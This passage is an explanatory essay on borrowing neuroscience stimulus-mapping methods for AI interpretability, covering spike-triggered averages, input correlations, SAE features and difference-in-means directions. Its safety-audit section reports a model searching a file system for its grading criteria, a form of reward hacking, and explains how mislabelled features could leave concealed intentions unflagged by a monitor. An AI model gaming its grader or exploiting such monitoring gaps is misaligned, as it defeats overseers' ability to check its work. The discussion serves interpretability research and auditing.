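# Lessons from neuroscience stimulus-mapping methods for probing what AI units encode

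## What it means to ask what a unit encodes

Neuroscientists use a family of methods called stimulus mapping to work out what a nerve cell responds to. They present many inputs, such as images or sounds, record how strongly the cell fires to each one, and infer which property of the inputs drives the cell. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of AI models, similarly run many inputs through a neural network and try to describe what makes one part of it active. Some do this for safety, because the people deciding whether to release a model would want to know if part of it becomes active when the model deceives a user or breaks a rule.

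In both neuroscience and AI research, the raw observation is one number per input. For a nerve cell, it is usually a count of spikes, the brief electrical pulges a cell uses to signal. For a unit in an AI model, it is an activation value. Nobody can try every input, since there are about 10^308 possible 32-by-32 images made of black and white pixels, and about 10^94 possible strings of twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Saying that a cell "encodes" vertical edges therefore means proposing a short rule that predicts its response to untried inputs.

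The rule depends on which inputs the researcher tried. The stimulus ensemble is the set of inputs shown, together with how often each kind occurs. If one laboratory shows a cell random checkerboards and another shows it photographs of forests, they are using different ensembles and can reach different accounts of the same cell. Similarly, suppose part of a language model responds both to steps in a recipe and to computer commands. A researcher whose text sample contains many recipes but no computer commands would conclude that it tracks recipes.

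### Units and features

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that takes a network's input and returns a single number. This includes individual neurons, channels and directions in activation space. In an image network, a channel is one small pattern detector applied across the whole picture. At each layer, the network's internal state is a list of numbers called activations, and a direction is a fixed weighted sum of that list, for example 0.6 times neuron 12 minus 0.8 times neuron 40. The definition excludes larger components, such as the attention heads that carry information between positions in a text.

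Researchers look beyond single neurons in language models because these are often hard to describe, as many respond to several unrelated things. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways brain research might make AI safer, cites estimates ranging from 0% to 35% for the share of units in language models that respond to only one concept.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common answer. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active "features" out of a very large number. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form. If x is the list of activations at one layer, the features are

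f = ReLU(W x + b)

where W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A second set of weights then tries to rebuild x from f. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many features active at once, so that typically fewer than 1% of them are above zero for any given input. The SAE that Kim and colleagues studied turns 3,584 activations in the language model Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 features. For text, each feature gives one value per token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A feature might be active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, or on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests misspelling.

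### Receptive fields, filters and the linear-nonlinear model

In neuroscience, a neuron's receptive field is the region of stimulus space that makes it fire. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) notes that people often use the term more loosely for the neuron's preferred stimulus, the input that gives the strongest response. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that "simple cells" in the visual cortex have small, edge-like receptive fields. Such a cell might fire when a particular spot in view is light on the left and dark on the right, but not when the whole spot is light.

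A filter expresses this as a list of weights, one for each component of the input. For example, a cell might receive four pixels in a row, each 1 for light or 0 for dark, and have the weights (+1, +1, −1, −1). The filter's output is the sum of the pixels, each multiplied by its weight, so it is highest when the left two pixels are light and the right two are dark.

A filter's output can be negative, but a real cell cannot fire a negative number of times, so the filter alone is not an adequate model. The linear-nonlinear model passes the filter's output through a fixed curve to give the response. The curve may set everything below zero to zero. Mineault and colleagues use a smoother curve in their simulations, where the mean spike count is exp(a·s + b), s is the filter's output, and a and b are constants. The count on each trial is drawn at random from a Poisson distribution with that mean,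 the usual model for counts of random events. With their constants, a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the four-pixel cell behaves as follows.

| Pixels | Filter output | Response with a cut-off at zero | Mean spike count, smooth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.46 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.50 |

This simple model can be wrong. Some cells in the visual cortex respond in much the same way when a bar shifts slightly to one side, and no single set of pixel weights reproduces this behavior. Mineault and colleagues note that a linear fit to a cell that is partly of this type stays imperfect no matter how much data the experimenter collects.

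An SAE feature has exactly the linear-nonlinear form, with one row of W as its filter and ReLU as its curve. An interpretability researcher can read the filter directly from the saved weights, whereas a neuroscientist would have to estimate it from recordings. But the filter applies to the model's activations, which many earlier layers have computed from the text. A description of the feature should identify which sentences activate it, and a researcher can't work that out from the filter's 3,584 weights alone.

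### Two families of method

One way to find out what a unit encodes is to collect the inputs that drove its response and see what they have in common. Neuroscientists call this reverse correlation. Its simplest form is the spike-triggered average, in which the experimenter takes the mean of all the inputs that came just before a spike and subtracts the mean of everything shown. If the four-pixel cell sees random patterns, the left pixels will be light more often than usual before a spike and the right pixels less often, so the difference has the shape of the filter. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the estimate is unbiased only for certain stimulus ensembles. The nearest AI counterpart is the list of top-activating examples. Researchers run a large body of text or images through the model, rank the inputs by how active the unit was, and look at the highest-ranked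 ones. Sentences can't be averaged the way pixels can, so someone has to read the examples and guess what they share. Because a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, another language model now usually does this.

The other way is to search for stronger inputs. In a closed-loop search, the experimenter uses each measured response to choose what to try next. For example, a program can breed new images from the ones that made a cell fire most. Activation maximisation is the counterpart for AI units. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Barrett and colleagues reproduce the results for VGG-M, an image classifier. Units in the early layers yield edges, those in the middle layers complicated textures, and those in the last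 layers something like whole objects. Nobody could meaningfully name the resulting picture for some of the middle units, so even a successful search may not produce a description.

### What a safety auditor needs from a description

A safety audit examines an AI model for dangerous or hidden behaviour to inform a decision about its use. Testers who only observe what the model does can miss problems they didn't think to test for. Mineault and colleagues think that looking inside the model could help testers catch some of these problems and distinguish between causes that produce the same behaviour, such as ignorance and deception.

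Anthropic describes one such procedure in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Its staff listed worrying concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating), and found SAE features that matched them. They then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which one of these features reached the top 1% of its usual range. In one flagged transcript, the model searched a file system for the criteria for grading its work while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active.

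The whole procedure depends on the labels. Oikarinen and colleagues hold that a good description lets a reader tell which inputs make the unit highly active. They illustrate the two ways a description can fail with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets: "dog" is too narrow because it excludes cats, and "animal" is too broad because it includes bears and flamingos.

In an audit, the narrow mistake can put a harmless label on a dangerous unit. For example, a unit might respond whenever the model conceals its intentions, but its top-activating examples happen to be passages from spy novels. An auditor who labels it "espionage fiction" will leave it off the list of features to watch, and transcripts in which the model conceals its intentions will go unflagged. The broad mistake causes false alarms, which Anthropic had to deal with in practice. Some features on its list became active because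 the model was only reading about the concept, or writing a story in which a character invoked it, and the pipeline had to remove those transcripts before anyone reviewed the rest. False alarms are less harmful than a missed deception, but they take up reviewers' time and could lead a developer to "correct" a model that had done nothing wrong.

A feature can also have exceptions that nobody would guess from its description. One of the researchers who tested Kim and colleagues' system found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had a feature of its own. This matters little for spelling, but an equally arbitrary gap in a deception feature would make it a poor way to detect deception.

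Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to sort the same 16,384 features by whether automatically written descriptions fitted them. The three sessions ended with 45 to 51% of features classed as "well explained". These figures are rough, because each researcher made fewer than 170 judgements by hand and a classifier, which was not very accurate, sorted the remaining features. When automatic scores alone decided, 58% of the features that a reference set marked as noisy, meaning that their examples showed no coherent pattern, passed as well explained. The exact percentage should not be given much weight, because the reference set had only 233 features and one of the developers settled its labels with a language model's help. The error is still worrying, because an auditor would be relying on descriptions of features that have no pattern to describe.

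The number of feature activations adds to the difficulty, because nobody checks so many labels by hand. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of activations, many of them from "boring" features that track syntax or particular words.

### How much neuroscience has to teach

People who know both fields disagree about how much help to expect from the older one. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) is the best-known statement of why the AI researcher's job is easier. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclaims any real knowledge of neuroscience and lists six advantages:

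- Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise or fatigue, and can return to the same neurons later.
- They have all the connections and also the strength of each one, which a wiring diagram of a brain would not give them.
- Many artificial neurons are copies that share the same weights. Olah puts early vision in the image network InceptionV1 at about 1,000 distinct neurons, against some 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex.
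- They can build an input from scratch to excite a neuron, which helps separate cause from correlation.
- They can switch neurons off, force them on, or edit single connections.
- Everyone can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector.

He adds as a bonus that the work raises fewer moral worries than experiments on animals.

The fourth item is the most relevant to descriptions. A neuron that is active on pictures of dogs' heads might detect the head, an ear, the way fur parts, or something in the background that tends to accompany dogs. Ranking photographs by activation will not easily separate these possibilities. If the researcher instead optimises an image from noise and a complete head appears, Olah's view is that the neuron must be detecting the whole head, because everything in the image is there because it raised the activation.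 He adds a caveat about the extra constraints researchers impose to keep such images legible.

The third item holds up less well today than the others. One team can study a thousand neurons one by one, but Kim and colleagues call it infeasible to do the same for the features of a typical SAE.

Barrett and colleagues had listed much the same advantages three years before Olah, adding that researchers can know every input a network has ever seen. They also observed that full access had not yet produced a theory of how and why these networks work. Mineault and colleagues argue that neuroscientists have had a "multi-decade head start" on taking apart black-box networks. They match methods from the two fields, pairing receptive-field mapping with the search for maximising inputs, stimulation of brain tissue with ablation and steering of AI models, and sparse coding with SAEs. AI researchers also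 face some disadvantages, since artificial networks may tangle concepts together more than brains do and don't place similar units side by side, as the cortex does with similar cells. But Mineault and colleagues acknowledge in their roadmap that much of the neuroscientist's toolkit exists to cope with noise and partial recordings, which AI researchers do not have, and that interpretability researchers may already have adopted many of the useful ideas.

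Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focus less on tools than on principles for reasoning. They describe how neuroscientists found cells that responded to faces and at first offered them as the explanation of how the brain represents objects. They took decades to distinguish what a cell responds to, what a whole population of cells represents, and what the rest of the brain does with it. Interpretability researchers then repeated a very similar process with image networks. They found units that detected recognisable objects, and only later learned that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. On this account, knowing the history of neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time.

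Others doubt that neuroscience's tools work well enough to borrow. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter introducing the views of eight neuroscientists, warns that silencing or stimulating part of a network can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong place, in both brains and AI models. It also warns that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *A Path Already Walked*, a paper about borrowing methods for analysing brain networks, takes a middle position and asks for "a disciplined import rather than a loose brain analogy", with the conditions for each borrowed method stated first.

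If most of neuroscience's mistakes came from scarce and noisy recordings, the advantages Olah lists remove most of the danger of repeating them. If they came from the choice of inputs, or from concluding too quickly that a cell that prefers faces is how the brain recognises faces, a researcher with perfect recordings could still repeat them.

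## Averaging the inputs that make a neuron fire

Researchers first used the spike-triggered average (STA) on the auditory nerve in 1968. Its mathematics is simple enough to show exactly when the average recovers a cell's filter.

### Computing the average

The experimenter plays a long random sequence, such as a flickering checkerboard, and records the spikes. Each input is a list of numbers, s, with one entry for each pixel's deviation from the average brightness. The list usually covers the last fraction of a second as well, because a cell responds to recent history and not only to the current frame. If n₁ spikes follow input s₁, n₂ spikes follow s₂, and so on, then

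STA = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …) − mean of all inputs shown

An input followed by two spikes counts twice, and one followed by no spikes drops out of the first term.

Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, applied this method to macaque ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. The display was a grid of squares whose red, green and blue intensities changed at random. For one cell, the average input 45 milliseconds before a spike was a bright spot with a faint darker ring around it. About 200 milliseconds before a spike, the average faded to plain grey, so nothing shown earlier affected whether the cell fired. One recording therefore showed which part of the display the cell responded to, how long an input could influence its firing, and how strongly it weighted each colour.

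Once the filter is known, the curve of the linear-nonlinear model is easy to estimate. The experimenter computes the filter's output for every input, groups inputs that have similar outputs, and averages the spike counts in each group.

The number of spikes limits how precise the filter can be. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues state that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of spikes and grows with the square root of the number of input components. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many spikes. Chichilnisky's example of a colour display with only 256 pixels, followed over 15 time steps, has 11,520 components. Some of the same researchers had found that cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) needed at least 100 spikes per component, in an analysis that looked for several filters at once. By that standard, the 256-pixel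 display would take 1.15 million spikes, or 16 hours of recording from a cell that fires 20 times a second. Experimenters therefore use coarse pixels or few of them. Recording more spikes does not reduce the biases that come from the choice of inputs.

### When the average points along the filter

Suppose a cell has a single filter k, so that its mean response to an input s is f(k·s), where k·s is the filter's output and f is the curve. Suppose also that the inputs are spherically symmetric, meaning that any two input vectors of the same length are equally likely. Chichilnisky gives a short proof that the STA then points in the same direction as k.

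The proof pairs each input with its mirror image across the line along k. If k points along (1, 1), for example, the mirror image of (3, 1) is (1, 3). The two have the same length, so the experimenter shows them equally often. They also give the same filter output, so they cause the same number of spikes on average. They therefore count equally in the average, and their sum, (4, 4), lies along k. Every other input has such a partner, so the whole average lies along k too.

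The shape of the curve f played almost no part in the argument. It can have a threshold, level off or even jump, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which. This is the great attraction of the method. The guarantee does depend on three conditions, which Schwartz and colleagues set out:

- The cell has to follow the linear-nonlinear model with one filter, and its spikes have to depend on recent inputs and not on its own earlier spikes. If it has several filters, the STA is a blend of them.
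- The inputs have to be spherically symmetric.
- The curve has to make the average input before a spike differ from the average input overall. A cell that squares its filter's output responds equally to an input and to its negative, so the two cancel and the STA is zero.

No real cell meets the first condition perfectly, since a neuron can't fire again immediately after a spike. Simulations with more realistic spiking produce somewhat biased filters, and Schwartz and colleagues regard the model as only a crude approximation. The experimenter controls the second condition.

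### Correlated inputs

In most images, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. The covariance matrix C records this in its off-diagonal entries, which show how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Its diagonal holds the variance of each pixel.

If the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with covariance C, the bias has an exact form. Each input can be split into a part that the filter's output predicts and a remainder that is independent of it. For Gaussian inputs the predictable part is always a multiple of Ck. The cell responds only to the filter's output, so its spikes favour no particular remainder, and the remainders average to zero. What survives is

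STA ∝ C k

Take two pixels, each with variance 1 and correlated at 0.8, and a neuron that reads only the first, so that k = (1, 0). Then

C = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]  and  C k = (1, 0.8)

The second pixel has no effect on the neuron, but it appears in the spike-triggered average (STA) almost as strongly as the first because it tends to be light when the first one is. Similarly, a word can fill an AI unit's top-activating examples merely because it accompanies the concept the unit responds to.

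To correct the STA, researchers multiply it by the inverse of C, which here has 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 elsewhere. The first entry becomes 2.78 × 1 − 2.22 × 0.8 = 1, and the second becomes −2.22 × 1 + 2.78 × 0.8 = 0, which restores (1, 0). They can get the same result by whitening the inputs (transforming them so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance), computing the STA, and transforming the answer back. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004), in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, note that this correction works for any elliptically symmetric distribution, meaning a stretched version of a spherically symmetric one.

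### Why whitening is not enough

Being uncorrelated does not make inputs safe, because spherical symmetry is a property of the whole distribution and whiteness only constrains pairs of pixels on average.

A neuron might have the filter k = (0.8, 0.5) and fire only when the filter's output exceeds 0.6. One experimenter lights or darkens a single pixel at a time, a design called sparse noise. Another sets both pixels independently to +1 or −1. In both stimulus sets the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so neither set needs whitening.

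| Ensemble | Input | Filter output | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | (1, 0) | 0.8 | Yes |
| | (0, 1) | 0.5 | No |
| | (−1, 0) | −0.8 | No |
| | (0, −1) | −0.5 | No |
| Both pixels | (1, 1) | 1.3 | Yes |
| | (1, −1) | 0.3 | No |
| | (−1, 1) | −0.3 | No |
| | (−1, −1) | −1.3 | No |

The first experimenter sees spikes only after (1, 0), so the STA is (1, 0), which is 32 degrees away from k. This STA implies that the neuron ignores the second pixel, although that pixel carries more than a third of the total weight. The second experimenter sees spikes only after (1, 1), so the STA is (1, 1), which is 13 degrees away from k in the opposite direction and implies that the neuron weights both pixels equally. Recording for longer would not correct either estimate.

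Schwartz and colleagues found the same two errors in simulations of a model neuron whose firing rate followed a smooth S-shaped curve. In one simulation, each input had ten components, with one at +1 or −1 and the rest at zero, and the STA leaned heavily towards one of the axes. In the other, they drew every component independently from a uniform distribution, and the STA leaned towards a corner. Independent uniform values fill a square (or, with more components, a cube), and the longest vectors point to the corners. Those inputs also drive the neuron hardest, so they pull the average towards them.

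The uniform case shows that independent pixels are not enough for spherical symmetry. Among ensembles with independent pixels, only the Gaussian one has it. An experimenter who replaces Gaussian noise with a black-and-white checkerboard, which is easier to generate and usually makes cells fire more, therefore loses the guarantee that spherical symmetry provides.

The bias may still be small or absent, depending on the neuron's curve. Suppose the neuron in the table cut off only negative values instead of having a threshold at 0.6. In the one-pixel ensemble it would respond with 0.8 to (1, 0) and 0.5 to (0, 1), and the STA would correctly point along (0.8, 0.5). Schwartz and colleagues point out that in their two simulations, too, the estimate is unbiased if the neuron is purely linear or only cuts off negative values. Many experimenters also rely on the filter being smooth compared with the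 size of a pixel. Its output is then a sum over many similar pixels, and such sums are close to Gaussian even when the individual pixel values are not.

Experimenters don't know the neuron's curve before the experiment, so Schwartz and colleagues advise those who use inputs that aren't spherically symmetric to also record the same neuron with inputs that are, and to compare the two filters.

### What natural images do to the estimate

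Photographs break the conditions in two ways. Their pixels are strongly correlated, and their intensities are lopsided.

The correlations make broad, gradual changes in brightness far more common than fine detail. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given width. In natural scenes, power (the variance at each frequency) is roughly proportional to the inverse square of spatial frequency. An uncorrected STA multiplies the cell's filter by this power at each frequency. If a cell were equally sensitive to one and four cycles per degree of visual angle, its STA would exaggerate the coarser pattern about sixteen times relative to the finer one.

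Experimenters flashed photographs of natural scenes to anaesthetised ferrets, recorded from simple cells, and averaged the photographs without correcting for the correlations within them. The resulting maps predicted each cell's preferred orientation very well (r = 0.91) but did not predict its preferred spatial frequency. This would be expected if the correlations are similar in every direction, because they would then make the map of a vertical edge detector coarser without changing its orientation.

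Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons*, tested how much correction helps. They recorded from V1 in monkeys watching films that imitated what an eye sees as it jumps around a photograph, then checked how well each estimated filter predicted a neuron's responses to new films. For one neuron, predictions from the uncorrected STA correlated at 0.48 with the real responses. A simplified correction, which treated the correlations as the same everywhere in the image, raised this to 0.67, and the full correction, which used the whole covariance matrix, raised it to 0.84. The full correction also beat the simplified one in each of seven neurons from the auditory forebrain of songbirds.

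### How the correction amplifies noise

In practice, experimenters can't just multiply by the inverse of C, because this can turn a small error in the STA into a large error in the filter. If the two pixels had a correlation of 0.99, which is more like neighbouring pixels in a photograph, the true STA of the neuron that reads only the first pixel would be (1, 0.99). If limited data put the second entry at 0.89 instead, the "corrected" filter would be about (6.0, −5.0). The neuron would look like an edge detector that compares the two pixels, even though it ignores the second.

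This happens because the two pixels hardly ever differ. The recording contains almost no evidence about how the neuron responds when one is light and the other dark, and the correction multiplies what little there is by a large factor to compensate. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) describe the general problem in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*. The correction divides each pattern of variation by how much the inputs varied along it, and in natural stimuli these amounts can differ by several orders of magnitude, so the rarest patterns, which are also the noisiest, can dominate the result.

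The usual remedy is regularisation, which constrains the estimate, for example by discarding any pattern whose variance falls below a cut-off. If the experimenter discards the difference between the two pixels and keeps only their sum, the estimated filter becomes (0.5, 0.5). This estimate is stable across recordings but still wrong, because it makes the neuron appear to respond equally to both pixels. With photographs, the discarded patterns are mostly fine detail, so regularised filters tend to be too coarse.

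Theunissen and colleagues show this with a simulated auditory neuron that responded to a single pitch, 2,000 hertz, at a single instant. White noise recovered the correct filter, but birdsong, speech and tone sequences recovered only smeared versions because they lacked the rapid and finely spaced variation needed to locate the filter precisely. They set their cut-off by trying several values and keeping the one whose filter best predicted held-out responses. This is sensible, but it favours filters that predict well over filters that are correct, and it may also have slightly inflated the figure of 0.84.

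For some properties, decorrelating the inputs makes no sense. *Figure-ground responsive fields of monkey V4 neurons estimated from natural image patches* deals with neurons in V4, a later visual area, that respond to whether part of an image belongs to an object or to its background. An object is by definition a large connected region, so its pixels have to be correlated. Removing the correlations would leave only the object's outline, and one could no longer ask how far the object extends.

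### Lopsided intensities

Natural inputs are skewed. A typical outdoor scene has many fairly dark points and a few very bright ones. Lesica and colleagues show that this skew biases the STA even when the inputs are uncorrelated. They simulated a neuron that adds two successive brightness values with weights 0.3 and −0.15 and sets negative results to zero. With Gaussian noise as input, the STA recovered the weights. They then drew each value independently from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. The STA now pointed in the wrong direction, and correcting for correlations changed nothing because the values were already uncorrelated.

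The error can be calculated by hand. The true weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.5, while the STA for an exponential distribution has the ratio 1 to −0.18, so the second value would seem to have little effect on the neuron. The sparse-noise example used the same kind of neuron, one that only cuts off negative values, but the STA didn't have this error there because every input was as likely as its negative. An exponential distribution doesn't have this balance.

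Lesica and colleagues compare the problem to testing which eye a neuron prefers. If an experimenter stimulates the left eye twice as often as the right and counts spikes, the left eye will seem to matter more than it does, so the experimenter should divide each eye's count by the number of times it was stimulated. Their correction similarly weights each whole input by the average probability of all inputs of its length, divided by the input's own probability. The weighted inputs are then spherically symmetric, meaning that inputs of equal length count equally. In a simulation using real outdoor light intensities, which were correlated and skewed, decorrelation improved the estimate of the neuron's filter, but recovering the filter required both corrections.

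The weighting requires an estimate of how probable every input is, which is easy when an input has two values and hard when it has roughly ten to a thousand, as in real receptive fields. It also can't make up for inputs that were never shown, such as (0.7, 0.7) when the experimenter lights one pixel at a time.

### Maximally informative dimensions

The STA compares the inputs before a spike with all inputs only by their means, and the distribution of the inputs can shift a mean in misleading ways. Tatyana Sharpee and colleagues developed another remedy, maximally informative dimensions, which does not rely on averages. It searches for the filter whose output gives the most information about whether the neuron will fire.

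The search starts from a candidate filter v. The experimenter computes its output x = v·s for every input and makes two histograms, one for all inputs, P(x), and one for the inputs that preceded spikes, P(x | spike). If v has nothing to do with the neuron, the two histograms look the same. The measure of their difference is the information per spike, in bits:

I(v) = Σ P(x | spike) log₂ [ P(x | spike) / P(x) ]

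A computer then adjusts v to make I(v) as large as possible. In a linear-nonlinear neuron, the input affects the spikes only through the output of the true filter k, so no other single filter can be more informative than k, whatever the inputs are. In the example with pixels correlated at 0.8, the filter (1, 0.8) mixes in a second pixel that has no effect of its own. This blurs the relationship between the filter's output and the spikes, which lowers the information. According to *Cooperative nonlinearities in auditory cortical neurons* (2008), the method removes the influence of correlations and is well defined even for complex, non-Gaussian sounds.

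The search for the most informative filter still can't recover what the inputs didn't test. For the neuron shown one pixel at a time, only one input in four causes a spike. The true filter (0.8, 0.5) and the wrong filter (1, 0) each give that input a unique output, so both provide 2 bits and the search can't distinguish them. The STA would have returned (1, 0) without indicating that another filter was possible. The search at least produces a tie, which an experimenter could notice by looking for it.

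The main drawbacks of maximizing information are that it takes more computation and data than the STA. The STA takes one pass through the recording, but no formula gives the maximum of the information, so the computer has to search for it step by step. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck at a local optimum, a filter that is better than its neighbours but not the best. The method also needs enough data to fill its histograms, which grow quickly as filters are added. With 20 bins per filter, one filter needs 20 bins, two need 400 and three need 8,000. When Schwartz and colleagues wrote their review, researchers had applied the method to one or two filters. Others have since looked for less demanding alternatives. *Discriminative Learning of Receptive Fields from Responses to Non-Gaussian Stimulus Ensembles*, for instance, tested several methods on simulated responses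 to recorded speech, with response curves ranging from a straight line to a sharp step.

Sharpee, Miller and Stryker compared the old and new approaches on real neurons in *On the importance of static nonlinearity in estimating spatiotemporal neural filters with natural stimuli* (2008). They recorded from simple cells in cat V1 while showing both noise and natural scenes, and estimated each cell's filter twice, once with a corrected STA and once by maximising information. With noise the two filters were similar, as the theory predicts. With natural scenes they could differ greatly, and the information-based filters predicted the cells' responses better. Regularising the STA also improved its predictions but systematically distorted the filters' sensitivity to different spatial frequencies, especially low ones, so a filter that predicts better is not always a more accurate picture of the cell.

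### Artificial or natural inputs

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether to avoid the problems of natural scenes by using artificial inputs such as Gaussian noise. Two essays from 2005 give the opposing cases. *In Praise of Artifice*, by Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon, argues that natural scenes are a poor tool for discovering what a neuron computes because they are so hard to control and interpret. Rust and Movshon recommend building models with carefully designed artificial inputs, then testing them with natural scenes. *A Natural Approach to Studying Vision*, by Gidon Felsen and Yang Dan, argues that natural scenes are also needed for discovery, because they can bring out behaviour that simple inputs never trigger.

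The case for natural scenes starts from evolution. *Complex Cells in the Brain's Vision Center Tune in to Natural Scenes* (2005) explains the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that brain circuits have adapted to represent the inputs an animal meets. A neuron tuned to such inputs may hardly respond to noise, and Theunissen and colleagues point out that an STA from a neuron that rarely fires is too noisy to use. Schwartz and colleagues agree that natural signals often drive neurons in higher brain areas better. They add that some bursts of spikes in the relay between eye and cortex are less frequent under white noise, so an experimenter who used only noise might miss them. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* also argues that simple inputs cover only a very small part of what V1 neurons respond to.

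There is also direct evidence that a filter measured with artificial inputs, even in a well-controlled experiment, can predict natural responses badly. A second filter for the neuron for which Theunissen and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.84, estimated from a rapid sequence of striped patterns called gratings, predicted responses to new natural films with a correlation of only 0.52. The comparison covers only one neuron and favours the filter estimated from natural films, which was tested on the same kind of input.

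*Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* reports a similar failure. The researchers mapped V1 neurons with dense noise and used the resulting filters to predict the voltage inside each cell. The predictions correlated with the recorded voltage at 0.77 for drifting gratings and 0.63 for dense noise, but only 0.35 for natural images moved as if by eye movements. Gratings moved in the same jerky way did just as badly, at 0.36, so much of the failure seems to come from sudden movement rather than from the natural scenes themselves. An experimenter could add that movement to an artificial input.

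Artefacts from natural images give Rust and Movshon's side some support. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in which Touryan, Felsen and Dan mapped V1 neurons with both white noise and whitened natural images. The two main filters were similar for both, and the natural images revealed them in far fewer presentations. But the natural images also produced extra filters that were artefacts of the analysis. The researchers recognised them because a simulation with the same images produced similar ones.

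Current practice often follows the division of labour that Rust and Movshon recommended. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (2026) estimated each cell's filter from an STA under white noise, then used it to predict responses to natural movies. It compared this classical model with one that also accounts for how much brightness varies within the receptive field, which a single filter averages away. There is a strong argument for using symmetric noise to measure a filter wherever the noise makes the neuron fire, but only other kinds of input can show whether that filter describes the neuron adequately.

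### When the neuron itself changes

The errors described so far come from the inputs and can occur even if the neuron itself doesn't change. Real neurons also adapt, so after a period of strong or slowly changing input, a cell may become less sensitive or start responding to different aspects of the input. If noise and photographs give different filters, each may correctly describe the cell in a different state.

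Theunissen and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they compared a V1 neuron's filters from gratings and from natural films. The grating filter had a single positive phase: the right pattern raised the firing rate, and the effect then faded. The film filter had both a positive and a negative phase. The gratings changed 72 times a second and the films only about three times, so the neuron may have adapted during each longer view. The two filters also preferred different spatial frequencies, but Theunissen and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real change or an artefact of the cut-off, which tends to discard high frequencies.

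Their songbird experiments offer a cleaner comparison because they designed the tone sequences to share many of birdsong's acoustic properties, including the power spectrum and the timing of sounds and gaps. They attributed the difference that remained between the corrected filters to nonlinear behaviour such as adaptation. In *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells*, Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020) similarly matched the overall contrast of their noise and natural scenes when studying cat V1, so that a contrast difference alone could not make the neurons adapt.

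A changed filter doesn't prove adaptation either. If a neuron's response is more complicated than one filter and a curve, different sets of inputs will exercise different parts of it, so the best single filter can change from one set to the next even though the neuron stays the same.

A simulation can help separate these possibilities. The experimenter gives a model neuron a known, fixed filter, feeds it both ensembles, and runs the same analysis on its responses. If the two estimated filters differ as much as those of the real neuron, the analysis is enough to explain the difference. If they agree, either the real neuron adapted or the model is too simple. Sharpee, Miller and Stryker's results suggest that the difference in their cat neurons was partly real and partly due to bias. The filters from noise and from natural scenes differed even when estimated with the information-based method,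 but the corrected STA exaggerated the difference.

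## Correlated inputs in descriptions of AI units

Features of ordinary text are often correlated, as they are in photographs. Passages about illness often mention hospitals, and true statements usually sound more plausible than false ones. An interpretability researcher who describes a unit from a sample of ordinary text may therefore describe something that only accompanies what the unit responds to.

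### Top-activating examples as reverse correlation

Reading a unit's top-activating examples is a form of reverse correlation. Keeping only the top 20 inputs is equivalent to giving the unit a very high threshold. With Gaussian inputs, a threshold doesn't change the direction of the spike-triggered average (STA), which is the average of the inputs that preceded a spike. But it leaves fewer inputs to average, which makes the result noisier.

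Summarising a unit's top examples is only loosely like computing a spike-triggered average (STA). An average is a fixed calculation, but a summary in words depends on what the reader, whether a person or a language model, notices. Researchers computing an STA also subtract whatever all the inputs have in common, a step that readers of top examples tend to skip. Someone who reads 20 top examples from a medical corpus may not realise that 20 random passages would have looked medical too.

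Text also has no natural equivalent of pixels, so nobody can write down a covariance matrix for everything a passage might be about. The neuroscientist's usual correction, multiplying by the inverse of the covariance, therefore can't be applied to a list of sentences, though it can be applied to the model's activations, which are lists of numbers. For activations, the analogy to the STA is exact.

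### Difference-in-means directions

Researchers often look for a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept, such as truth. They collect passages that have the concept and passages that lack it, record the model's activations for both, and subtract one mean from the other:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

If a fraction p of the passages have the concept, the mean of all the passages is pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋. It follows that

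μ₊ − mean of all passages = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

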